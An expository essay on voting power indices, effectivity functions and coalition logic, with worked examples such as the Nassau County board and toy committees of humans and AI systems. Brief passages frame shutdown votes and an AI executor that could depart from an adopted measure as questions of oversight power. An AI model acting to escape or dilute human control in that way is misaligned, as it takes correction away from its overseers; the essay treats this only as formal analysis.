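# Voting power indices as graded measures of what coalitions can force

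## Coalitions, simple games and the idea of a power index

A voting power index gives each member of a decision-making body a number that measures how far that member's vote can affect the body's decisions under its rules. Political scientists have computed such numbers for the US Electoral College, the Council of the European Union, the UN Security Council and the governors of the International Monetary Fund. A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its voting power. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) opens with a council of three whose members hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes, where a simple majority passes a proposal. No member has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so each needs exactly one ally. The member with 48 per cent therefore has no more power than the member with 15 per cent.

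Power indices build on the yes-or-no question of whether a group can get a given result whatever everyone else does. This question is useful for groups but too coarse to measure how much a single member matters. In most bodies no member can force anything alone, so the answer is "no" both for a member whose vote often decides the outcome and for one whose vote never does.

### Six supervisors and thirty votes

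John F. Banzhaf, an American lawyer, made the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, the best-known example. In the textbook version, the two supervisors of the town of Hempstead had 9 votes each, North Hempstead had 7, Oyster Bay had 3, and the small cities of Glen Cove and Long Beach had 1 each. A measure needed 16 of the 30 votes to pass.

Each supervisor is a *player*. A *coalition* is any set of players considered as acting together, from a single player to all six. Counting the empty set too, which is convenient, six players can form 2⁶ = 64 coalitions. On this board a coalition is *winning* if its members hold at least 16 votes and *losing* if they hold fewer. The two Hempstead supervisors have 18 votes together, so they form a winning coalition. One Hempstead supervisor and the supervisors from Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach have 14, so they form a losing one.

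A complete list of which coalitions win and which lose is a *simple game* if it meets three conditions: the empty coalition loses, the coalition of all players wins, and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, paraphrase the third condition as requiring that more support for a bill cannot hurt it. A *weighted voting game* is a simple game in which each player has a weight and a coalition wins exactly when its total weight reaches a *quota*. The usual notation lists the quota first, then the weights, so the county board is [16; 9, 9, 7, 3, 1, 1].

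Felsenthal and Machover dislike some of this vocabulary, with reason. In ordinary politics a coalition is an alliance whose members have agreed to work together, but here the word implies no agreement. "Losing" is also misleading, because people who vote against a bill that fails get what they wanted. The field took these terms from game theory and still uses them.

None of the six supervisors can pass a measure alone, because the largest holds only 9 of the 16 votes required. None can block a measure alone either, because any five of them hold at least 21 votes. The supervisors differ in how they affect whether a coalition of the others wins. A player has a *swing* wherever a coalition wins with that player and loses without that player.

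The five players other than the first Hempstead supervisor can form 32 coalitions. A coalition with neither the second Hempstead supervisor nor North Hempstead has at most 5 votes, and the first supervisor's 9 bring it only to 14, short of the 16 needed. A coalition with both has at least 16 and already wins. The first supervisor therefore has a swing exactly when the coalition includes one of those two but not the other. There are two ways to choose that one and eight ways to include or exclude the three small members, which makes 16 swings. By the same count, the second Hempstead supervisor and North Hempstead also have 16 swings each.

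Oyster Bay, by contrast, has no swings. A coalition with two of the three large members has won before Oyster Bay joins, and a coalition with at most one of them has no more than 9 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 14 votes after it joins, too few to win. The two cities have no swings for the same reason. Oyster Bay and the cities together cast a sixth of the board's votes, but under this rule those votes could never change a decision. North Hempstead, with 7 votes, has as many swings as a supervisor with 9.

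The quota of 16 in this famous example is probably historically wrong. The county charter forbade the supervisors of any one town to cast more than half of the board's total vote, a clause that the New York Court of Appeals quoted in *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970), but Hempstead's 18 votes of 30 come to 60 per cent. If the board needed 19 votes instead, Hempstead's two supervisors could not win without help, and the swings would change considerably even with the same weights.

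| Supervisor | Votes | Swings with a quota of 16 | Swings with a quota of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead 1 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Hempstead 2 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| North Hempstead | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Oyster Bay | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Glen Cove | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long Beach | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each count in the table is out of 32. With the higher quota, Oyster Bay has as many swings as North Hempstead, despite having fewer than half as many votes. The two cities each get a single swing, when the Hempstead supervisors vote together, with 18 votes, and everyone else is outside the coalition. So the charge that three members had no power depends on a three-vote difference in the quota. The example still illustrates the arithmetic, but it also shows that a score is of little use if it is calculated from the wrong rule.

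A member with a positive weight can still be a *dummy*, a player without a single swing. Felsenthal and Machover illustrate this with Luxembourg. From 1958 to 1972, in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each and Luxembourg had 1, with a quota of 12. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members of a coalition had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because all their weights were even.

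Many voting rules cannot be represented by weights. In a parliament with members A, B and C in one chamber and D, E and F in the other, where a bill needs a majority in both, the coalitions ABDE and ACDF both win. If the first gives E to the second in exchange for C, the resulting coalitions are ABCD and ADEF, which both lose because each is one vote short in one chamber. If weights existed, the two winning coalitions together would weigh at least twice the quota, and the two losing coalitions less than twice the quota. But each pair contains A and D twice and the other players once, so the two totals must be equal, and no such weights can exist. Napel uses a trade of this kind to prove the point for another game, and counts the US federal legislative system, with its House, Senate, Vice-President and President, among the real rules that no weights can represent. Weights can represent the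 UN Security Council if one ignores abstentions, with 7 for each of the five permanent members, 1 for each of the ten others, and a quota of 39. Even when weights exist, the simple game is more basic, because swings depend only on which coalitions win and which lose.

### Where the indices came from

Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, is the first person known to have tried to measure voting power. He feared that each state's members in the new House of Representatives would vote as one and that this would give the large states more than their fair share of power. In a 1788 pamphlet he argued that a state's power need not be proportional to its number of votes. According to Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, his rough method seems to have been to count the minimal winning coalitions to which a state belonged, meaning those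 that would lose if any member left. They add that he had no real ground for complaint. If the thirteen delegations had voted as he feared, with 65 votes in all and a quota of 33, a count of swings would have been almost exactly proportional to their votes.

The British geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose gave the subject its first proper theory in 1946, with the newly founded United Nations in mind. He started with a voter's success, meaning how often the decision goes the way that voter votes if everyone votes as if by the toss of a coin. Success alone overstates influence, because a dummy succeeds half the time by luck. Luxembourg, a dummy, was on the winning side in 32 of the 64 ways the six countries could vote, while France was on the winning side in 42. The excess of 10 equals the number of France's swings, because for each of the 32 ways the other five can vote, France can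 vote yes or no. If France has no swing, the outcome is fixed and matches one of its two possible votes; if it has a swing, the outcome follows its vote and matches both. Penrose took the excess over one half as the measure of power. He also argued that a nation's voting power in a world assembly should grow with the square root of its number of voters, but hardly anyone took notice of his work.

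In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik approached the problem from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can gain by making binding agreements. Shapley had just proposed a way to estimate what each player can expect from such a game, and the two applied it to simple games. Their index thus uses a different idea of power, a player's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Few of their readers had heard of Penrose, so they got the credit for founding the field. Felsenthal and Machover hold that mixing the two ideas, influence over the decision and a share of the prize, confused the subject for decades.

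Banzhaf's first paper appeared in 1965, after the US Supreme Court had begun to require that one person's vote be worth as much as another's. Without knowing Penrose's work, he returned to the idea of power as influence and counted the voting combinations in which a member could change the result. Three years later, Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, applied the count to presidential elections and found that a voter in New York State had 3.312 times the power of a voter elsewhere in the country. Miller (2009), in *A Priori Voting Power and the U.S. Electoral College*, also finds that voters in the largest states have a substantial advantage, though the small states' extra electoral votes reduce it. Banzhaf noted that such a figure measures only the power that lies in the rules, and leaves out party strength, persuasion, intimidation and the weather. Writers now call this *a priori*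 power, meaning power computed from the rules alone, without information on what the players want or usually do.

The sociologist James Coleman arrived at much the same quantity again in 1971, apparently unaware of Banzhaf's work. He argued against Shapley and Shubik that most collective decisions leave nothing to divide. When a committee passes a bill, the result affects everyone, winners or not, and what matters is who controls whether it passes. He also distinguished a member's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it.

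In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), New York's highest court adopted Banzhaf's standard, under which a legislator's power is the ability to affect the fate of a measure by his vote. The court gave an example, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York quoted in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), that a legislator with 60 per cent of the votes has 100 per cent of the power when a simple majority decides. Nassau County then wrote decisive votes into its own law. Its 1972 plan, as the Second Circuit describes it in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1984), gave the six supervisors 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2 votes and set the quota at 71, one more than Hempstead's two supervisors held together. The members with 3 and 2 votes each have three of the 54 swings, or 5.6 per cent. The court's table gives Hempstead's two supervisors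 54.6 per cent together, but a recount gives them 30 of the 54 swings, or 55.6 per cent. In 1993 residents were still suing over the system, relying on a 1989 Supreme Court decision that they read as a rejection of Banzhaf's method.

### From "can force" to "how much"

These writers could take the list of winning coalitions as given, because the rules of a vote determine it. Other procedures have moves, vetoes, delays and more than two possible results, so someone has to work out what each coalition can achieve. A separate literature deals with that task. In 1982 Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced the effectivity function, which lists the sets of outcomes to which each coalition can confine the result, whatever the others do. Marc Pauly's coalition logic of 2002 is a formal language for stating that a given coalition can force a given result. Both describe only whether a coalition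 can force a result, not the degree to which it can.

If the table of what coalitions can force yields a simple game, one can count its swings and compute a power index. This becomes pressing when humans and AI systems decide together, for instance on whether to shut down a running system. A human overseer may hold a vote that never changes the outcome, as Oyster Bay does under the quota of 16. Even a voter with many swings may be unable to force an outcome alone. North Hempstead has a swing in half of all cases under that quota, yet it can neither pass nor block a measure against the opposition of the other five supervisors. It is therefore an open question how much a count of swings tells us about *enforcement power*, the ability to make an outcome happen or to prevent it against the opposition of everyone else.

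## Writing down who can force what

To find out what each coalition can force, an analyst lists the players, the possible outcomes and the options open to each player, then states the rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of options. Game theorists call this description a *game form*. It leaves out what the players want, which suits a measure of a priori power.

For example, a board might have five members, three of them humans (H1, H2 and H3) and two of them AI systems (M1 and M2). Each member must vote yes or no on one proposal at a time, and the board adopts a proposal if at least three members vote yes. The possible outcomes are "adopted" and "rejected", and there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of votes.

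For each coalition S and each set of outcomes B, the analyst asks whether the members of S have a joint choice that keeps the result inside B whatever everyone else chooses. If they do, S is *effective* for B, and B belongs to the list E(S). The function E, which gives such a list for every coalition, is the *effectivity function*. In symbols:

B ∈ E(S) if and only if there is an s such that, for every t, o(s, t) ∈ B

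Here, s is a joint choice by the members of S, t is a joint choice by everyone else, and o is the outcome rule.

On the board, the three humans are effective for {adopted} because if they all vote yes, the proposal passes in all four ways the AI systems can vote. The two AI systems are not effective for {adopted}, because even if both vote yes, the humans can defeat the proposal by all voting no. We can check the other coalitions the same way.

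| Coalition | Sets of outcomes it can force |
|---|---|
| Any with two members or fewer | {adopted, rejected} |
| Any with three members or more | {adopted}, {rejected}, {adopted, rejected} |

The set {adopted, rejected} contains every possible outcome, so every coalition is effective for it, even the empty one. Of the ten coalitions with three members, one has three humans, six have two humans and one AI system, and three have one human and both AI systems. One human and both AI systems can therefore force either result against the other two humans.

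Each option on the list must be a whole plan, including the player's replies to whatever they will have seen. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, describes two people who each put on a white or a blue shirt. If they dress at the same moment, each can force only the colour of their own shirt. If one of them sees the other's shirt before choosing, that person can also force the shirts to match by following the plan "wear the same colour". On the five-seat board, it makes no difference whether M1 and M2 read the human votes before casting their own, because their two votes still cannot outweigh three that agree.

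Whether the list should include forbidden actions is also debatable. Peleg studies legal rights and includes only legal strategies. Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, count an action as available even if it is illegal, or if the coalition does not know about it or want to take it. Their wider list seems better when the concern is what an AI system could do, because a rule does not by itself stop a system that can break it.

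### Conditions on the table

Some conditions follow directly from the definition and help to catch mistakes. *Monotonicity in outcomes* means that a coalition that can keep the result inside B can also keep it inside any set that contains B. *Monotonicity in coalitions* means that a coalition keeps all its powers when it gains members, since the larger group can repeat the smaller group's joint choice. *Superadditivity* means that if coalitions S and T have no members in common, and S can force B and T can force C, then together they can force the overlap of B and C. In the shirt example, one person can force the first shirt to be white and the other can force the second to be white, so together they can force both to be white.

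Superadditivity implies that two disjoint coalitions can never force incompatible results, because together they would have to force an empty set of outcomes, and some outcome has to occur. It also implies monotonicity in coalitions, as Peleg notes. If S can force B and newcomers join, the newcomers can at least force the set of all outcomes, so the enlarged coalition can force the overlap of that set with B, which is B itself.

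Monotonicity in coalitions can fail in a table of rights. Peleg's example is a taxi driver who may smoke when he is alone in his car, but not if his passengers object. Peleg regards such conflicts as marginal and usually assumes them away. They would seriously distort a count of swings, because a winning coalition could become a losing one by gaining a member. A table of abilities avoids the problem, since the driver and a passenger acting together can still ensure that he smokes.

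The conditions are also nearly enough to guarantee that a table describes a possible procedure. *On effectivity functions of game forms* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2010) states that an effectivity function comes from some game form exactly when it is monotone and superadditive, a result Moulin proved in 1983. An analyst who derives a table from a statute can therefore check those properties to find out whether any procedure could produce it.

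Pauly, whose coalition logic rests on the same kind of table, wanted a version that also covers infinitely many outcomes and outcomes that never occur. He called an effectivity function *playable* if it is monotone in outcomes and superadditive and meets three further conditions:

- No coalition can force the empty set.
- Every coalition can force the set of all outcomes.
- All players together can force B unless the result is certain to fall outside B anyway.

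His theorem claimed that the playable functions are exactly those that come from strategic games, his term for game forms. Every such game gives a playable function, but in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini found playable functions that no game produces.

Their counterexample has one player, and the outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force every infinite set of numbers, and the empty coalition can force every set that omits only finitely many. The table satisfies all of Pauly's conditions. In a real game, however, the lone player would pick an option and a particular number would result, so the player could force a set containing only that number, and the table includes no such set.

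Goranko and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding one requirement. A playable function is *truly playable* if there is a smallest set among those that the empty coalition can force. Every game has such a set, which consists of the outcomes that can occur. The truly playable functions are exactly those that come from games. *Beyond Ability* (2026), a paper on the logic of power, still cites Pauly's theorem in its original form. This is harmless for committees, since Goranko and colleagues also proved that every playable function with finitely many outcomes is truly playable.

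### One simple game for each set of outcomes

*Decomposable Effectivity Functions* (Otten, Borm and colleagues, 1995) writes an effectivity function as a grid of zeros and ones. Each row stands for a coalition, each column stands for a set of outcomes, and an entry is 1 if the coalition can force that set. The row for a coalition S gives the list E(S), and the column for a set B shows which coalitions can force B. If we call those coalitions winning and all others losing, the column is nearly always a simple game, as the three conditions on simple games show.

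1. **Adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one.** Suppose S wins and T contains S. The members of S repeat the joint choice that forces B, and the other members of T do as they like. Everyone outside T is also outside S, so nothing they choose can take the result out of B. Hence T wins.
2. **The empty coalition loses.** It has no choices to make, so it forces B only if every combination of options ends in B. It therefore loses as soon as one attainable outcome lies outside B.
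3. **The coalition of all players wins.** It faces no opponents, so it needs only one combination of options that ends in B. There is one whenever B contains an attainable outcome.

Every set that contains some but not all of the attainable outcomes therefore gives a simple game, and an effectivity function is a family of simple games. With k attainable outcomes there are 2ᵏ − 2 such sets: two for k = 2, six for k = 3 and fourteen for k = 4. Outcomes that can never occur add no further games, because including them in B does not change who can force B.

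For the five-seat board, the columns for {adopted} and {rejected} are the same simple game, [3; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], in which 16 of the 32 coalitions win. They match because the board uses majority rule and has an odd number of members. If adoption needed four yes votes, forcing adoption would take four members, but any two could force rejection.

With three outcomes the columns can differ much more. Peleg works through an example by the philosopher Allan Gibbard in which Angelina can marry Edwin, marry the judge or stay single, and nobody marries without consent.

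| Set of outcomes | Coalitions that can force it |
|---|---|
| Angelina stays single | Any with Angelina, and Edwin with the judge |
| She marries Edwin | Any with both Angelina and Edwin |
| She marries the judge | Any with both Angelina and the judge |
| She marries one of them | Angelina with at least one of the men |
| She does not marry Edwin | Any with Angelina or Edwin |
| She does not marry the judge | Any with Angelina or the judge |

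In the column for a marriage to Edwin, the judge is a dummy, because Angelina and Edwin need no help from him and neither can marry the other with only his support. But he can prevent his own marriage without anyone's help, so it makes sense to ask how much power he has only after specifying the outcome.

Two kinds of column are not simple games. If B contains every attainable outcome, all coalitions win, including the empty one, and if B contains no attainable outcome, no coalition wins. No player has a swing in either case, which is correct because nobody's choice affects whether the result lies in B. An average over many sets of outcomes should exclude these columns, because they would lower every player's score towards zero.

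Chance can produce a column without winners even when the outcome is possible. In a game form, a full set of choices fixes a single outcome, an assumption that Li and Ju argue is too strong. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frame*, give the example of a vase on a table. Someone can tilt the table, and the vase may then fall and break. A broken vase is thus a possible outcome that even all the players together cannot guarantee.

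Li and Ju also question the assumption that players can always combine their choices freely. If two people share a room with one chair, either can sit down but both cannot sit at once, so superadditivity fails. The columns are still monotone, because a larger coalition needs only some feasible way to complete the smaller coalition's choice, and one must exist if that choice was possible.

### From a simple game back to the table

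The *standard effectivity function* is the usual way to turn a simple game back into an effectivity function. It lets each winning coalition force every non-empty set of outcomes, and each losing coalition force only the set of all outcomes. For the majority game of the five-seat board, it reproduces the original table exactly.

On the board that needs four yes votes, only coalitions of four or five win the simple game for adoption. The standard function therefore leaves every pair powerless, although any pair can force a rejection. The simple game for rejection gives a worse result. Two members are enough to win it, so the standard function would let H1 and H2 force adoption while M1 and M2 force rejection, which is impossible. To rule this out, Otten and colleagues require a *proper* simple game, in which the players outside a winning coalition never form a winning coalition themselves.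 The standard function is then superadditive. The game for rejection is not proper, but it correctly describes who can force a rejection. The error comes from treating the power to force one result as the power to force any result.

With more than two outcomes, some authors reduce the whole table to one simple game by counting a coalition as winning only if it can force every outcome. *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* (2017), a survey of research on voting procedures, uses this definition. One of its examples is voting by veto, in which each voter in turn strikes out one alternative and the last one left is the result. With three voters and four alternatives, one voter can exclude any single alternative, two voters can exclude any two, and only all three together can pick the result. Under the survey's definition, only the coalition of all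 three wins, so the standard function would show each voter as unable to exclude anything.

The same loss occurs in Angelina's case. Only all three people together can force each of the three outcomes, so the compressed game requires unanimity, and the table rebuilt from it omits her power to stay single. *Effectivity and Power* (Karos and Peters, 2016) defines power indices on the effectivity function itself, so a score can depend on the issues at stake.

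### What the table leaves out

Even the full table omits parts of the procedure. The same survey describes a three-player game in which a kingmaker names one of the other two players king, and the king then picks one of three alternatives. Any two players can force any alternative, and no player can force anything alone. A majority vote among three people has the same effectivity function. The kingmaker never picks an alternative, but any score computed only from the table must give him the same value as each possible king.

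Chen and colleagues study a finer record than the usual table, whose entries they call *alpha powers*. Their record lists a coalition's *actual powers*, the exact sets of outcomes that its joint choices leave open. In their example, two robots control a warehouse gate. Robot a can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision to robot b, which sends its own command at the same time. If the delegation function breaks, the gate closes whenever robot a delegates. The alpha powers are the same whether or not delegation works, because in both cases robot a can force the gate open or closed and robot b can force nothing. The actual powers differ, because robot a can leave both results open only if delegation works.

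On the five-seat board, the distinction changes only the row for the full board. Any coalition of up to four members can vote in a way that leaves both results open. Four members, for instance, can cast two yes and two no votes. The votes of all five members determine the result, so the full board has {adopted, rejected} as an alpha power but not as an actual power.

This is also why power indices need alpha powers. If B were {adopted, rejected} and a coalition counted as winning whenever B was one of its actual powers, every coalition of four would win but the full board would lose. Adding a member would turn a winning coalition into a losing one, so the column would not be a simple game.

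### Where tables go wrong

Leaving a player's option out of the table can make coalitions that include that player look weaker than they are, and coalitions without that player look stronger. Suppose H1 chairs the five-seat board and can take a proposal off the agenda, which counts as a rejection. An analyst who knew only the voting rule would count 16 coalitions that can force adoption and 16 that can force rejection. In fact only 11 can force adoption, because a coalition now needs H1 and at least two others, and 21 can force rejection, because H1 can do it alone.

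Omitting a player causes a more serious error, because "whatever everyone else chooses" covers only the players on the list. Suppose a director who does not sit on the board can annul any proposal it adopts. The five-player table still lists 16 coalitions as able to force adoption, but none of them, not even the full board, can do so without the director.

Describing outcomes too coarsely causes a different kind of error, in which every entry in the table may be true but important columns are missing. Li and Ju describe Adam and Bob, who are shut in a laboratory where toxic gas is about to leak. Each can put on a gas mask or do nothing, and each survives only if he wears a mask. If the analyst distinguishes four outcomes, one for each combination of survivors, the table shows that each man can force his own survival. If the analyst records only whether both survive, the table shows that each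 man can force a death by doing nothing and that neither can guarantee that both live, but it no longer shows that each can save himself.

"Adopted" can be too coarse in the same way. Suppose M1 carries out whatever the five-seat board adopts and can depart from the text. The three humans can still force the board to adopt a measure, but they need M1's cooperation to ensure that it is carried out as written.

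## Choosing an index and computing it

The two main power indices use the same swings but weight them differently. A small game shows how both work. A human supervisor oversees two AI systems, M1 and M2, and an action goes ahead if the supervisor consents and at least one AI system helps carry it out. In weighted form the game is [3; 2, 1, 1], with the supervisor's weight first. The winning coalitions are the supervisor with M1, the supervisor with M2, and all three. The two AI systems have only 2 votes between them, so they lose without the supervisor.

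### The two formulas

Let n be the number of players, and let v(S) be 1 if coalition S wins and 0 if it loses. The Banzhaf measure of player i is

β(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every coalition S of the other players. The bracket is 1 if i has a swing at S and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts swings, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of coalitions the others can form. The Shapley–Shubik index is

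φ(i) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where s is the number of players in S, and s! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to s, with 0! equal to 1. The fraction is the share of all orders of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are s! ways to arrange those who come before i, and (n − s − 1)! ways to arrange those who come after.

For the supervisor, the four coalitions of the other players give these terms:

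| AI systems in the coalition | Supervisor has a swing | Banzhaf weight | Shapley–Shubik weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| M1 only | Yes | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| M2 only | Yes | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Both | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Adding the weights in the rows with a swing gives the supervisor a Banzhaf measure of 3/4 and a Shapley–Shubik value of 2/3. M1 has a swing only at the coalition that contains the supervisor but not M2, so its values are 1/4 and 1/6. M2 has the same values as M1.

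Listing the six orders gives the same Shapley–Shubik values. In the two orders where the supervisor comes first, the AI system that comes second completes the winning coalition, so M1 does this once and M2 does it once. In the other four orders, the supervisor comes second or third and turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

With more players the weights diverge further. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a survey of indices used to explain the outputs of AI models, compares them for eight players. The Banzhaf measure gives a weight of 1/128 to each of the 128 coalitions of the other seven. The Shapley–Shubik index gives 1/8 each to the empty coalition and the coalition of all seven, but only 1/280 to each coalition of three or four. A player whose swings come in very small or very large coalitions therefore scores higher on the Shapley–Shubik index than on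 the Banzhaf measure.

The three Banzhaf measures in the supervisor game are separate probabilities, not shares of a total, so they need not add up to 1. Their sum is 5/4, and dividing each by 5/4 gives the normalised Banzhaf index, 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, by de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, gives the same figures for the same game written with different weights.

Napel warns that the measure can no longer be read as a probability once it is rescaled. Suppose the rule now requires all three players to agree. M1 still has a swing in one case out of four, when both other players join. But its normalised index rises from 1/5 to 1/3, solely because the supervisor's measure has dropped from 3/4 to 1/4. The Shapley–Shubik index also rises, from 1/6 to 1/3. Anyone who looked only at these shares would conclude that M1 had gained power.

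### The probabilities behind the numbers

A swing makes a difference only if the others happen to form the right coalition, so each index contains an assumption about how likely they are to do so. The game theorist Guillermo Owen devised a function that makes the assumption visible, the *multilinear extension*. It gives the probability that a winning coalition forms if every player j joins independently with probability xⱼ:

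f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ v(S) × (product of xⱼ for j in S) × (product of 1 − xⱼ for j outside S)

In the supervisor game, let the supervisor join with probability h and the AI systems M1 and M2 with probabilities a and b, all independently. The action goes ahead if the supervisor and at least one AI system join, so its probability is f = h(a + b − ab). The difference between f at h = 1 and f at h = 0 is a + b − ab, which is the probability that the supervisor's choice determines whether the action goes ahead. If both AI systems join with probability p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)². For M1 the corresponding difference is h(1 − b), since M1's choice affects the outcome only if the supervisor joins and M2 does not.

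Philip Straffin showed in 1977 how two assumptions about the probabilities lead to the two indices. Under his *independence* assumption, each player's probability is drawn separately, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each player therefore joins half the time overall, independently of the others. Setting p = 1/2 gives the supervisor a Banzhaf measure of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

Under his *homogeneity* assumption, all players share a single probability p, again with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Some proposals appeal to nearly everyone and others to almost no one. The supervisor's average chance of deciding is the integral of 1 − (1 − p)² from 0 to 1, which is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, the Shapley–Shubik value. For M1, the integral of p(1 − p) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Homogeneity always gives the Shapley–Shubik value because the integral of pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 equals s!(n − s − 1)!/n!,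 the weight in the Shapley–Shubik formula.

The scores at particular values of p vary widely:

| Probability p that each player joins | Supervisor decides | M1 decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As p falls to 0, so does the supervisor's chance of making a difference, although the rule has not changed. The action still requires the supervisor's consent, but if the AI systems almost never join, that consent almost never makes anything happen. So the score of 3/4 depends on the fair coins as well as the rule, and is little guide to the influence of a supervisor whose AI systems habitually refuse. An a priori measure leaves such habits out on purpose. It uses fair coins because we don't know what the others will choose, and that reason no longer holds once there is a record of what they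 do.

The fair-coin assumption also works badly when the quota is high. If every member of a large body votes by tossing a fair coin, about half the votes are in favour, so the other members' votes hardly ever come near a quota of three quarters. De Raaij and colleagues found this problem in Ontario County, New York, which chooses the weights of its 21 supervisors so that their shares of Banzhaf power match their shares of the population. For decisions with a three-quarters quota, a computer search gave the Town of Victor, with 14.1 per cent of the population, 26.5 per cent of the weight. Any member with more than 25 per cent can block such a decision alone, so Victor had a veto even though its normalised Banzhaf index still matched its population share almost perfectly.

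De Raaij and colleagues propose setting p equal to the quota instead, so that close votes become common. This reduced the distortion in their tests on New York counties. But it creates a problem for anyone who starts from a simple game, because different quotas can describe the same game, and each quota gives a different p. If the supervisor holds 50 per cent of the votes and each of two AI systems holds 25 per cent, quotas of 60 and 70 per cent have the same winning coalitions. Yet the supervisor's chance of deciding is 0.84 with p = 0.6 and 0.91 with p = 0.7.

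### Axioms

Another way to choose an index is to list properties that a good one should have and prove that only one index has them all. Both indices satisfy three such axioms:

- **Anonymity.** A player's score depends on the player's role in the game and not on the player's name.
- **Null player.** A dummy scores 0.
- **Transfer.** Take any two games with the same players. Form one new game in which a coalition wins if it wins in both, and another in which it wins if it wins in at least one. A player's scores in the two new games have the same sum as that player's scores in the two original games.

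Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975 that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only index that satisfies these three axioms and makes the scores of all players add up to 1. In 1979 he and Shapley proved that the Banzhaf measure is the only one that satisfies the same axioms and makes the scores add up to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

The proofs start from games in which a fixed group must agree and everyone else is a dummy. Anonymity gives the group's members equal scores, so each of t members scores 1/t if the scores must add up to 1, and 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ if they must add up to the Banzhaf total. The transfer axiom then extends these values to every other simple game.

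In the supervisor game, a coalition wins if it contains the supervisor and M1, or the supervisor and M2. A member's score is therefore the sum of its scores in the two games where one of these pairs must agree, minus its score in the game where all three must agree. The supervisor scores 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index and 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4 on the Banzhaf measure. M1 is a dummy in the second pair's game, so it scores 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6 and 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 = 1/4 respectively.

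These theorems give only limited help in choosing an index. The indices differ only in the last axiom, and the Banzhaf version of it already mentions swings, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that we should count swings. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, hold that the case for the Banzhaf measure rests on its meaning as a probability and that the axioms add nothing to it. They think axioms are the only plausible justification for the Shapley–Shubik index. They regard the story about players who join in random order as only a representation, and point out that Shapley and Shubik called it "just a convenient conceptual device".

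In a weighted voting game, the choice between the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index affects the size of the scores but never the ranking of the players. In other voting games it can also affect the ranking, as in an example that Napel takes from Straffin. Suppose a proposal needs the approval of two panels of four. On the first panel, any two members can approve it. On the second, one member has 2 votes, the other three have 1 each, and approval takes 3 votes. A member of the first panel has a Banzhaf measure of 12/64, against 11/64 for a one-vote member of the second. The Shapley–Shubik index reverses the order, with 39/420 for the first and 44/420 for the second. If humans sat on the first panel and AI systems held the one-vote seats on the second, each human would have more power than each of those AI systems by the Banzhaf measure, but less by the Shapley–Shubik index.

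### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover trace such disagreements to the two ideas of power behind the indices. The Banzhaf measure captures influence, which they call *I-power*, and the Shapley–Shubik index captures the expected share of a prize, which they call *P-power*. I-power assumes only that each member votes on the merits of the proposal. P-power assumes that members bargain and make binding agreements over something like ministries in a coalition government, so it makes no sense where a secret ballot prevents members from showing how they voted.

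I-power can be stated as an absolute quantity because a member's probability of deciding the outcome can be interpreted without knowing anyone else's. P-power is always relative, since a larger share for one member leaves less for the others.

This division between the indices is somewhat too neat, because under Straffin's homogeneity assumption the Shapley–Shubik index is also a probability of being decisive. Napel also interprets the index without a prize. Suppose the members choose a policy on a scale, such as the size of a budget, and their ideal points are drawn independently from the same distribution. The result is the pivotal member's ideal point, and each member's chance of being pivotal is their Shapley–Shubik index. The index can therefore measure influence when members shape the content of a proposal as well as vote on it.

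Napel describes another measure of prize power, the *nucleolus*. It is the division of the prize that makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, where a complaint is what a coalition could win minus what its members receive. Studies of bargaining in committees support it as a measure of prize shares. In the supervisor game, the nucleolus gives everything to the supervisor. If M1 received any positive share a, the supervisor and M2 would together receive only 1 − a, although they could win the whole prize without M1. Because either AI system can replace the other, the supervisor can make them compete.

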